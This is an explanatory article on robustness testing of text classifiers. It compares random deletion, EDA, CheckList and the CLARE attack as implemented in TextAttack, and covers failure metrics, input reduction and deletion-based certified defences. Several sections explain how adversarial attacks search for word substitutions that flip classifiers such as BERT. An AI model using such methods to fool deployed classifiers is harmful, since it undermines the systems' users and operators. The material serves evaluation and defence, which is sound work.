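# EDA, CLARE, CheckList and random deletion as robustness tests for text classifiers

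## What it means to test a text classifier by editing its input

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, topic classifiers sort news stories into sections, and toxicity classifiers flag abusive comments. One way to judge how far to trust a classifier is to change a text in a way that should not affect its label, run the classifier on both versions and check whether the label stays the same. Random deletion, EDA, CheckList and CLARE are four widely used ways of producing the changed version. All four edit single words or short phrases, and TextAttack, an open-source library, implements all four.

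An invented sentence serves as the running example:

> I didn't enjoy the 3 films Anna showed us in Paris

The example sentence's correct label is negative. Its eleven words include a contraction, a negation, a number, a person's name and a place. The label depends on one word, "didn't", which is both the contraction and the negation. Without it, "enjoy" would make the sentence positive.

### Why held-out accuracy can overstate how well a classifier works

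Developers usually check a classifier on held-out data: they set aside some labelled examples before training, then count how many the classifier labels correctly. The weakness is that these examples come from the same collection as the training data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out sets contain the same biases as the training data, and that a single overall figure makes it hard to see where a model is failing.

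A bias of this kind can give the classifier a shortcut. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain the word "never". A classifier that relied on "never" would score higher on both the training data and the held-out data, because the same annotators' habits shaped both.

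A classifier with high average accuracy can also do very badly on some kinds of input. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a toxicity classifier from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and it labelled 92.6% of test comments correctly. They split the comments into 16 groups by correct label and the demographic identity each comment mentions. Accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%, not much better than guessing at random between two labels.

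A classifier that relies on a shortcut does worse when the shortcut stops working. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that tries to discard any cue whose link to the label is unstable. Across nine combinations of dataset and misleading cue, ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points higher on held-out data of the same kind, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower when the cue pointed to the wrong label. In all nine, a developer going by held-out accuracy would have chosen the model that did worse once the cue misled it. The researchers built these cues into the data, though, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary datasets.

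Not every suspicious pattern matters. Ravuru and Srivastava searched two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, for word patterns that BERT might use as shortcuts. Of the 13 patterns they could test, BERT used none as a shortcut. Their explanation is that words like "awful" are part of what makes a review negative, so recognizing them is the task itself. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one training run per dataset, covers only patterns that a short line of code can express, and doesn't show that sentiment classifiers are safe. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, a BERT classifier got 91.5% of the held-out SST-2 sentences containing a negation right, yet it failed 84.8% of the time on simple constructions like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

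### The edited copy as a test

A correlation between "never" and the label "contradiction" in a dataset does not show that a given model uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for such dependence by changing one thing in the input while holding the rest as steady as possible. They had one language model rewrite each input to remove the suspect pattern but keep the meaning relation, and a second language model check the rewrite. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the suspect label moved. Of the ten patterns they tried on MNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, on six. One strongly correlated pattern had no reliable effect on either model.

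Researchers call such an edit a perturbation. Swapping "Paris" for "Lisbon" in the running example is one. Writing *f*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives to a text *x*, and *x*′ for the edited copy, the test asks whether *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*). The failure rate is then

failure rate = (number of texts with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / (number of texts tested).

The correct label isn't in that formula, so nobody has to supply one. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers often need to test code without knowing the right output in advance. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 0.7312, but knows that sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) must agree and can check that they do. Engineers call this metamorphic testing. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to language, calling it an invariance test, and ran their sentiment version on unlabelled airline tweets.

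If an edit doesn't change a text's correct label but the classifier labels the original and edited versions differently, the test fails and at least one of those labels is wrong. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one is wrong. A pass proves much less, because the classifier may have given both versions the same wrong label. For example, a program that labels every text "negative" passes every invariance test.

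These tests depend on the edit being label-preserving, meaning that the correct label stays the same after the edit. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task as well as the edit. Replacing a place name in a tweet does not change its sentiment. But Ribeiro and colleagues also worked on a task in which the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In that task, if two questions about population match, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them means they no longer do.

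Text is harder to edit than an image without changing the correct label. Someone testing an image classifier can add faint noise to a photograph of a cat and be confident that it still shows a cat. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, observed that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they gave up on building their tests by paraphrasing. A count of changed answers after automatic edits therefore includes both the classifier's mistakes and cases where the edit really did change the correct label.

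Where labels exist, testers often give each edited copy its original's label and report how much accuracy drops from the originals to the copies. This can badly understate the effect of the edits, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, and an edit turns 40 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.5%, although 75 answers have changed. The same thing happens outside classification. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making edits, gives twelve multiple-choice science questions where a small change of wording turned a language model's correct answer wrong, although a separate model had judged the two wordings equivalent. Mean accuracy alone would have suggested no effect. The twelve cases were hand-picked, so they show that such changes occur but not how often.

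### Oversensitivity and overstability

A classifier can be oversensitive, changing its answer when it should not, or overstable, keeping its answer when it should change.

| | Classifier keeps its label | Classifier changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | Right behaviour | Oversensitivity |
| **Correct label changes** | Overstability | Right behaviour |

Jia and Liang contrasted their own tests with the noisy photographs. They tested reading comprehension systems, which answer a question from a paragraph, by adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Adding a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" changed the answer from John Elway, which was correct, to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which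 measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The systems treated two sentences as equivalent because they shared words, and overlooked differences that affected the answer.

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tested dialogue models for both faults. Some edits should not change the model's reply, such as shortening "Ben ate the carrot" to "Ben ate carrot". Others should change it, such as turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee". One system, DynoNet, withstood every edit that had worked on the others. Niu and Bansal concluded that it was stable because it used only the names and other entities in a message.

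One system can have both faults. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports both in programs that grade essays, based on experiments with three models on eight essay prompts.

The four methods test for oversensitivity. Their edits are supposed to preserve the label, so a classifier does better the more often its answer stays the same. A classifier with DynoNet's fault would do very well on them. Catching overstability requires edits that are meant to change the label. If "didn't" is removed from the running example, for instance, a classifier that still outputs "negative" has failed.

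### Where the four methods came from

One of the first uses of edited texts was augmentation, which means enlarging a small training set by adding edited copies of its texts, each with the same label as its original. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), for example, turns "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life" and adds the copy to the training set with the original's label. The copies don't have to be good English, and their labels don't always have to be right, as long as the extra data helps the model learn.

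An adversarial example is an edited input that a model gets wrong, although a person would give it the same label as before the edit. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a short remark praising an actor's performance changed a BERT sentiment classifier's output to negative, with a reported confidence of 100%. An attack is a procedure that searches for such an edit by querying the model under test, known as the victim model. An augmenter edits text at random, without querying the model.

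Wei and Zou published EDA ("easy data augmentation") in 2019 as a way to enlarge small training sets. It makes each copy of a text with one of four random edits: replacing words with synonyms, inserting a synonym, swapping two words, or deleting words.

Random deletion, the last of EDA's four operations, removes each word with a fixed probability. Testers also use it alone, as one of the simplest possible edits.

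Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList in 2020 to help developers find bugs by testing one language skill at a time. Some of its invariance tests replace a name, place or number with another, or switch between forms like "didn't" and "did not".

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, released in 2020 and published in 2021) introduces an attack called CLARE. It blanks out a spot in the text, has a masked language model (one trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides) propose ways to fill it, and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

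EDA augments training data, random deletion is one of its operations, CheckList is a debugging method, and CLARE is an attack. For a while there was little reason to compare them, and even attacks were hard to compare with each other. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2020 that each attack had its own code repository, that researchers evaluated attacks on different texts and victim models, and that publications left out small details needed to reproduce the work. They responded with TextAttack, a library that builds attacks from interchangeable parts and reuses the same parts for augmentation.

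The first paper on TextAttack covered 16 attacks and included EDA as an augmenter, but neither CheckList nor CLARE was among the attacks. CLARE was added in version 0.2.15, as both an attack and an augmenter, according to TextAttack's *Releases*. Version 0.3.11, from August 2026, still offers EDA, CheckList and CLARE through one command, `textattack augment`, according to the TextAttack project page. That page doesn't list random deletion as a recipe of its own, but the TextAttack documentation includes a separate augmenter class for it, which users can call with a few lines of Python.

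The command takes a file of texts, the name of a recipe, the share of words to change and the number of copies to make, and returns a file of edited texts. Switching from EDA to CLARE requires changing only one word of the command. This made it very easy to run the methods side by side on the same data, and to interpret the results as if the methods were settings of a single tool.

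## Random edits and edits chosen to cause an error

TextAttack offers CheckList and CLARE under both `textattack augment` and `textattack attack`. The edits are much the same, but `augment` picks among them at random, while `attack` searches for one that causes an error. A tester can report either result as a percentage of failures, but the percentage from `augment` measures how often random edits cause errors, while the one from `attack` measures how often the search finds an edit that does.

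### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues build every attack from four parts. The transformation takes a text and returns a list of edited versions, such as every version of the running example with one word replaced by a synonym. The constraints are yes-or-no checks that remove unsuitable versions. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking whether the classifier now gives a wrong label. The search method uses the classifier's output to select which versions to try and which to edit further.

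TextFooler, the attack that turned "perfect" into "spotless" in the earlier example, has these parts:

| Part | TextFooler's version | Does an augmenter have this part? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Swap a word for one with a similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents how people use the word) | Yes |
| Constraints | Similar word embedding, same part of speech, similar sentence embedding | Yes |
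| Goal function | Any label except the correct one | No |
| Search method | Greedy search, starting with the words that matter most to the classifier | No |

An augmenter has no use for a goal function or a search method because it never queries the classifier.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, use the term "search space" for all the edited texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints let through. In symbols, the search space of a text *x* is

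*S*(*x*) = { *T*(*x*) : *C*ⱼ(*x*, *T*(*x*)) is true for every constraint *j* },

where *T* is the transformation and each *C*ⱼ is a constraint. An augmenter draws a text from *S*(*x*) at random, and an attack looks through *S*(*x*) for an error.

The number of possible edited texts grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible substitutes, a word can stay or change in *T* ways, which gives (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 edited texts. With only two substitutes per word, the eleven words of the running example give 3¹¹ − 1 = 177,146. No attack can try them all on a long text, so every practical search method checks only some of them.

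### How the augmenter picks an edit

The code of TextAttack's *Augmenter Class*, as it stood in 2024, goes through these steps for each text:

1. Multiply the number of words by the share of words to change (10% by default) and drop the fraction. If that gives zero, use one.
2. Starting from the original text, list the edits that the transformation offers, leaving out words that a constraint protects.
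3. Remove any edited text that is already among the finished copies, then any that fails one of the remaining constraints.
4. Pick one of the remaining texts at random, each with the same chance.
5. If the text needs more changed words, go back to step 2 and edit it further. Otherwise, save it as a finished copy.
6. Start again from the original until the loop has run once for each copy that the user asked for.

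The rounding in step 1 makes the default setting much harsher on short texts. In the running example, 10% of eleven words rounds down to one. Any text of up to 19 words has one word deleted or changed, which is a third of a three-word comment but about 5% of a 19-word sentence. Failure rates at "10% of words" on tweets and on long reviews therefore come from edits of quite different strength.

Step 4 gives every candidate text the same chance, so words with more substitutes are changed more often. If a thesaurus lists eight substitutes for "showed", one for "films" and none for the other words, the augmenter will change "showed" eight times out of nine. Word deletion doesn't have this imbalance, because each word can be deleted in only one way.

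If no candidate is left at step 3, the loop stops and saves the current text. If this happens on the first iteration, the saved copy is identical to the original, so the classifier gives it the same label and the test counts it as a pass. If 60% of the texts are unchanged and the classifier fails on 10% of the others, the failure rate over all texts is only 4%. A tester should therefore report coverage, the share of texts the method could change, next to any failure rate.

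The augmenter also sorts its copies alphabetically before returning them, so keeping the first of several copies is not a random choice.

Two options, both off by default, change the augmenter's output. With `high_yield`, the augmenter keeps every candidate that has enough changed words instead of drawing one. This gives many more copies in about the same running time, but the copies from one pass share all their edits except the last. Texts with more candidates also produce more copies, so they get extra weight in an average over all copies. With `fast_augment`, the augmenter collects candidates in the same way but stops as soon as it has enough, then draws the requested number from the pool. Under either option, the pool also includes the text as it was before the last edit, which has one edit too few. For a one-word edit that text is the original, so it is worth checking for unchanged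 copies here too.

### Rules about which words may change

TextAttack's augmenters for deletion, EDA and CLARE share TextAttack's two default constraints. They cannot edit a word they have already edited, and they cannot edit stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "in". CLARE also requires a minimum sentence similarity. The CheckList augmenter has only the rule against editing a word twice.

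The rule against repeated edits has no effect when the augmenter changes a single word. At the default setting, it matters only for texts of at least 20 words.

The stop-word rule can matter a lot because its list, which comes from the widely used language-processing library NLTK, includes "not" and "didn't". Where the rule applies, it prevents changes to the word that the running example's label depends on. It would also stop CheckList from expanding "didn't" into "did not", which is probably why the CheckList augmenter omits the rule.

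An augmenter may still edit stop words even if the stop-word rule is in its list of constraints. Before using a constraint of this type, TextAttack checks whether it is compatible with the transformation, and the stop-word rule's code imports a function that tests whether a transformation consists of word swaps. Deleting or inserting a word is not a swap, so the rule may do nothing for those edits. Testers who rely on the rule should check a sample of the edited texts to see whether words like "not" survive.

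### How an attack looks for an error

Many attacks use greedy search with word importance ranking. The search first estimates how much each word matters to the classifier. It removes the word, or puts an unknown-word marker in its place, and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, write the importance of the word *x*ᵢ as

importance(*x*ᵢ) = *P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*(*y* | *x* without *x*ᵢ),

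where *y* is the correct label and *P* is the probability that the classifier gives it. The search then takes the words in order of importance. At each word it tries every substitute in the search space, keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on. It stops when the label changes or no words are left.

Suppose a classifier gives the running example a 90% probability of being negative, and removing "enjoy" lowers this to 60%, more than removing any other word the constraints allow the search to change. The search starts with "enjoy" and finds that replacing it with "relish" lowers the probability to 70%. It keeps "relish", tries substitutes for "films" and finds that "flicks" lowers the probability to 55%. Changing "showed" to "screened" then lowers it to 45%, which changes the label to positive. None of the three edits would have changed the label alone.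 A random augmenter that changes one word cannot find this error, and one that changes three words would need to choose this combination or a similar one.

Ranking the words takes one query per word, and the rest of the search takes at most one query per substitute. Full greedy search instead tries every substitute at every position, keeps the best single edit, and repeats. Beam search does the same but carries forward several of the best texts, commonly four or eight. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) keeps a population of edited texts and mixes them with the best ones found so far.

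### Four ways to count failures

Suppose a tester has *N* texts, each with a correct label.

| Measure | Formula | How the edit was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (originals classified correctly − edited copies classified correctly) / *N* | Usually at random |
| Prediction-flip rate | texts whose label changes / *N* | Usually at random |
| Attack success rate | correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an error / correctly classified texts | By search |
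| Accuracy under attack | correctly classified texts for which the attack finds no error / *N* | By search |

The prediction-flip rate is the failure rate of an invariance test, and the accuracy drop can never exceed it. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, the flip rate was 7.5% and the accuracy drop was 0.5 percentage points.

Attacks skip texts that the classifier already gets wrong, which is why the two attack measures have different denominators. They are linked by

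accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, on 3,000 sentences from SST-2, and it reached 77.30% accuracy. TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 2.23%, an attack success rate of 97%. HotFlip, which also swaps words, reduced it only to 64.57%, a success rate of about 16%. The attacks differ in their candidate words, constraints and search methods, so neither result alone measures the classifier's robustness. The TextAttack documentation recommends against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for this reason.

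OpenAttack, another attack library, divides the number of successes by the number of texts attacked. This matches the formula in the table only if the tester has first removed the texts the classifier got wrong.

For random edits, the closest counterpart of the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after one random edit. In the example of 1,000 reviews, this is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The two rates have the same denominator, but they still differ in how the edit is chosen.

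### Why a random edit and a search give different numbers

Take a classifier and a text with 20 allowed edits, each of which changes the label with probability 0.03, independently of the others. One random edit causes a failure 3% of the time. A search that tries all 20 succeeds unless every one of them leaves the label alone, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Random edits and attacks can give very different failure rates for the same classifier. An augmenter estimates how often the classifier fails on a typical edit, while an attack estimates how often at least one allowed edit makes it fail. If the classifier fails on 3% of random edits, a search over 100 allowed edits would find a failure about 95% of the time.

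The same thing can happen by accident when a tester makes several randomly edited copies of each text. If a text counts as a failure when any of its four copies changes the label, the expected rate in this example rises from 3% to about 11%. TextAttack's EDA augmenter makes four copies by default and its basic augmenter makes one, so this count would make EDA look more damaging even if its edits were no worse. Averaging over the copies of each text avoids the problem.

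Real edits are not independent. Some texts sit close to the boundary between two labels, and many small edits will push them over it, while an emphatic review may survive everything. Substitutes for the same word also tend to have similar effects, so if "movies" is harmless in place of "films", "pictures" probably is too. How much a search gains over a random edit depends on how the failures are spread across texts. Here are four invented ways to get a 3% failure rate from random edits, again with 20 edits per text:

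| How the failing edits are spread | Random edit fails | Search over all 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of texts fail on every edit, the others on none | 3% | 3% |
| 10% of texts have six failing edits each, the others have none | 3% | 10% |
| Every edit fails independently with probability 0.03 | 3% | 46% |
| 60% of texts have exactly one failing edit, the others have none | 3% | 60% |

A 3% flip rate is compatible with a search success rate anywhere from 3% to 60%, and neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how the flips are spread across texts. If an attack may change several words, the success rate can exceed 60%, because edits that don't change the prediction individually can change it in combination.

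Zhan and colleagues measured how removing one word changes the importance ranking of the others. They ranked the words of 500 texts by importance, removed the least important word from each text and ranked the remaining words again. On Movie Reviews, a set of single sentences averaging about 18 words, 45.5% of words changed rank on average across three models. On Yelp reviews, which average about 136 words, 72.4% did. Most of the changes were swaps between words of similar importance, so the most influential words often stayed near the top. Even so, an edit that has little effect on the original text may have more effect after another edit.

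An attack can miss a failing edit because it searches only some of the possible edits. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on 500 movie reviews with substitutes from HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. Greedy search with importance ranking succeeded on 53.6% of the texts, and PSO succeeded on 82.4% with the same substitutes and constraints. At least 28.8% of the texts therefore had failing edits that the ranked search missed. An attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of texts with a failing edit, and the true share may be much higher.

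### Random and guided search over the same edits

A comparison must hold the transformation and constraints fixed to show how much the search adds. Yoo and colleagues did this with three sources of substitutes. They also ran a greedy search that visits words in random order but still queries the classifier at each word to find the best substitute.

With substitutes from a word-embedding space and strict similarity limits, random order succeeded on 17.6% of the movie reviews and full greedy search on 20.6%. With HowNet substitutes, the figures were 48.8% and 78.6%. Greedy search therefore beat random order by 3 percentage points in the first space and about 30 in the second, but changing the space alone raised greedy search's success rate by 58 points. A paper that introduces a new search method and looser constraints together could easily credit the search with gains that came from the constraints.

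Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) came closer to a truly random edit in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. Their random baseline visits words in random order and tries one random substitute for each. It keeps the substitute if that makes the correct label less likely and otherwise restores the original word. They attacked BERT on movie reviews and on SNLI, a dataset with the same three labels as MNLI. Both of their settings required the substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word. The strict setting also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and between the original and edited sentences, while the relaxed setting required 0.7.

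| Dataset | Constraints | Random baseline succeeds | Greedy search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Strict | 11.5% | 20.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Relaxed | 33.6% | 84.6% |
| Movie Reviews | None | 68.3% | 100% |
| SNLI | Strict | 10.1% | 19.9% |
| SNLI | Relaxed | 47.3% | 89.1% |
| SNLI | None | 70.0% | 100% |

Under strict constraints, the random baseline reached about half the success rate of greedy search, using 5.4 queries per movie review instead of 35. Berger and colleagues attributed this to the small search space. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, the average word in the embedding space has only 0.72 possible substitutes, and words with at least one have 2.63 on average, so a random choice is often the best one. They concluded that researchers could learn little about search methods from common benchmarks because the constraints were too strict.

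The strong results for random edits without constraints are misleading. The random baseline changed about half the words in each successfully attacked movie review, while greedy search changed 9%. Replacing half the words without checking meaning will often change the correct label too, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer in many of those "successes".

Guided search also beat random choice in other experiments. Zhan and colleagues attacked TextCNN, a small convolutional network, with HowNet substitutes. On Yelp reviews, picking the next word at random succeeded 83.0% of the time, compared with 91.6% for ranking words by importance, 96.4% for full greedy search and 98.5% for PSO. On the much shorter movie reviews, the same methods succeeded 57.0%, 68.5%, 77.7% and 83.9% of the time. A long review has so many words to change that even a poor order usually finds a change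 that causes an error. The best methods also need many more queries. On Yelp, PSO needed about 51,000 per text and random order 252. *LimeAttack* (2023), which describes an attack that sees only the classifier's label, reports that choosing words at random instead of by importance lowered the success rate by 9% on Movie Reviews and 6% on SST-2, with BERT as the victim and a limit of 1,000 queries.

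Even the random versions in these studies query the victim model and use its outputs, so they are weak attacks rather than augmenters. Berger's baseline starts with a single random edit and can then try other words, so one random edit alone can do no better. The gap between an augmenter and a search over the same edits is therefore probably larger than reported.

The gap should also differ between the four methods. Deleting one word from the running example gives at most eleven edited texts. CLARE's augmenter uses a language model to generate up to 50 replacements for each word, or up to 550 in all before the constraints remove any, and it can also insert words and merge pairs of words. A search therefore has far more chances to find an error among CLARE's edits than among the deletions, even if a typical CLARE edit does less damage than a typical deletion.

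## Random deletion and the loss of information

Random deletion only removes words, so it needs no thesaurus, name list or language model, and the arithmetic of the test is easy to work out. But it sometimes removes a word that the label depends on, so the original label no longer applies.

### Two versions of the operation

Wei and Zou define the operation in one line: remove each word in the sentence with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of words lost therefore varies from copy to copy. The chance that a sentence of *n* words loses exactly *k* of them is

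P(*k* words lost) = (*n* choose *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

If each word in a ten-word sentence is deleted independently with probability *p* = 0.1, the sentence loses one word on average, but only 38.7% of copies lose exactly one. Another 26.4% lose two or more, and 34.9% (0.9¹⁰) lose none. The classifier's answer can't change on an unchanged copy, so if it changes on 5% of all copies, it changes on 7.7% of those that lost at least one word.

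Any given word, such as a negation, disappears from 10% of copies, regardless of sentence length. If a tester makes four copies, there is a 34% chance that at least one lacks the negation.

In TextAttack's version, every copy of a text loses the same number of words. The code removes one word at a time and never deletes the only word of a text, so one-word inputs come back unchanged. The two versions differ most on short texts:

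| Words in text | EDA: copies left unchanged | EDA: chance that a given word goes | TextAttack: words deleted | TextAttack: chance that a given word goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 10% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 11 | 31.4% | 10% | 1 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 13.5% | 10% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 10% | 4 | 10% |

The deletion augmenter in TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes* also applies the stop-word rule. In theory, TextAttack could therefore never delete the negation from the running example, while EDA would delete it from one copy in ten.

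In practice the stop-word rule has no effect on deletion, because it covers only word swaps. In TextAttack, a rule that doesn't apply to a transformation leaves every position in the text open to change. The library has a check that accepts both swaps and deletions, but the stop-word rule doesn't use it.

The rule does work on swaps. In TextAttack's tutorial, an augmenter that misspells words makes ten copies of "What I cannot create, I do not understand." All ten leave "do not" unchanged but misspell "What", although "what" is a stop word, because the comparison is case-sensitive and the list is in lower case. For the same reason, the rule would not protect a negation that opens a sentence, as in "Not worth the money".

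Both versions can therefore turn the running example into "I enjoy the 3 films Anna showed us in Paris", whose correct label is positive. EDA's version deletes "didn't" from 10% of copies and TextAttack's from 9.1%. The test then fails a classifier that correctly switches to "positive" and passes one that ignores negation. Deleting "enjoy" leaves "I didn't the 3 films Anna showed us in Paris", which has no clearly correct label. Anyone who uses deletion on sentiment data should at least set aside the copies that lost a negation.

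### When the answer depends on one word

If a deletion changes the answer, the classifier depended on the missing word. Whether that is a fault depends on the word, so someone has to look at what was deleted. A classifier that switches from negative to positive when "Anna" disappears is oversensitive, because the name has nothing to do with the sentiment. But if "awful" disappears from "an awful film", nothing in the remaining text supports a negative label, so the switch is no evidence against the classifier.

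Random deletion is an inefficient way to find such words in short texts. In the running example, eleven queries cover every one-word deletion, while a single random copy has a one-in-eleven chance of deleting the word that matters. Deleting each word in turn also gives the importance score that many attacks use to rank words. But this method misses redundant evidence. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", deleting either word alone may change nothing, even if the classifier relies entirely on the two together.

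### When the answer survives without the evidence

Deletion can also expose overstability, in which a classifier keeps its prediction after the words that justified it are removed. A deletion rate of 10% will rarely reveal this because most of the evidence remains, so finding it takes much heavier deletion.

The classifier's confidence also matters. A two-label classifier has to label "the 3 in Paris" either positive or negative, and neither label is better than the other, but it should not assign one with 95% confidence.

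Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. The method removes the word that matters least to the model's current answer, recomputes the importance of the remaining words, and repeats until just before the answer would change. Measuring importance by deleting each word in turn is slow, so they estimated it from the gradient (how quickly the model's output responds to small changes in each word's embedding), which selected the same words. A beam search of size five helped them find the shortest possible remaining text.

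They ran it on three tasks: SQuAD, where a model answers a question from a paragraph; SNLI; and VQA, where a model answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. On average, 2.3 words remained on SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 on SNLI. The model still correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" when it was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

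To find out whether the remnants still held enough information, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had got right, and gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the remnants to another. The model's answers were the same on both by design. People did much worse on most of the remnants:

| Task | People, full text | People, remnant | People, remnant after the model was retrained |
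|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

Crowd workers also compared each remnant with a version of the same length made by random deletion. They preferred the remnant between 42% and 62% of the time, so the remaining words looked almost arbitrary to them.

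Often a single deletion made the question unanswerable. In one example, the paragraph described where the Panthers and the Broncos had practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asked about the Broncos. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right label and never shows it an input to which no label fits. Overfitting alone did not explain the result, because input reduction found similar remnants in versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training. The data may also be a cause, since SNLI, like MNLI, has words that give away the label, and a remnant such as "dancing" might really be a good clue. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI remnants to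 a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which fits both explanations.

Their remedy was to continue training on two goals at once: high probability for the right label on full texts, and high entropy on the remnants, meaning probability spread evenly over the labels. In symbols, they maximized

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ H(*f*(*y* | *x̃*)),

where *f* gives the model's probabilities, *x* is a full text with label *y*, *x̃* is a remnant, H is entropy and λ sets the balance. Accuracy on full texts hardly moved. The average remnant grew to 5.0 words on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA, and people did better on the new remnants in every row of the table except SNLI's neutral class. The gain on SNLI was small. Randomly shortened texts of the same lengths did not work as a substitute in this training.

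Input reduction is a search, so it shows that most inputs have *some* nonsensical remnant that the model answers confidently. Randomly deleting words to reach the same length would probably change the model's answer more often. Feng and colleagues got similar results with input reduction on sentiment analysis, where there is only one text to shorten, but all their models predate BERT. TextAttack includes input reduction as a goal function, so testers can run it on newer classifiers.

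Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) later found the same fault in image classifiers, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They masked 95% of the pixels in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and still got confident predictions, although people could not recognize anything in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. Combining several models reduced the problem, as did input dropout, which blanks out random parts of the input during training.

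### Deletion as a defence

Random deletion at very high rates can also protect a classifier. In this form of randomized smoothing, an ordinary "base" classifier labels many randomly shortened copies of a text, and the most common label becomes the output. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, proved that for many inputs the output cannot change unless an attacker makes more than a certain number of edits. They call this guarantee a certificate and the number of edits its radius. The certificate holds against any attack within that radius.

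The proof relies on the fact that a deleted word cannot influence the base classifier. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* words, and each copy drops each word with probability *p*. With probability *p*^*r*, a copy drops all *r* of the replaced words. What remains is exactly what the original text would have left with the same positions deleted, so the base classifier gives the same label. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − *p*^*r* of the copies. If the leading label has a vote share of *v*₁ and the runner-up has *v*₂, the leader stays ahead as long as

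*v*₁ − (1 − *p*^*r*) ≥ *v*₂ + (1 − *p*^*r*),

which gives

*r* ≤ log((2 + *v*₂ − *v*₁) / 2) / log *p*.

With *p* = 0.9, the radius is five words for a vote of 95% to 5% and two words for a vote of 70% to 30%.

Inserting or deleting a word shifts the positions of all the words after it, so copies of the original and edited texts no longer line up. Huang and colleagues handled this with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Any shortened copy made up only of those words can come from either text. Replacement is the worst case for the bound, so the formula covers any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements.

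The radius has a ceiling. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than log(½) / log *p* edits:

| Deletion probability *p* | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 10% (EDA's usual rate) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 99.5% | 138 |

Random deletion at EDA's rate gives no robustness guarantee, and a useful guarantee requires deleting most of the text. Ordinary classifiers tend to do badly on the remaining fragments, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs on shortened copies of the texts.

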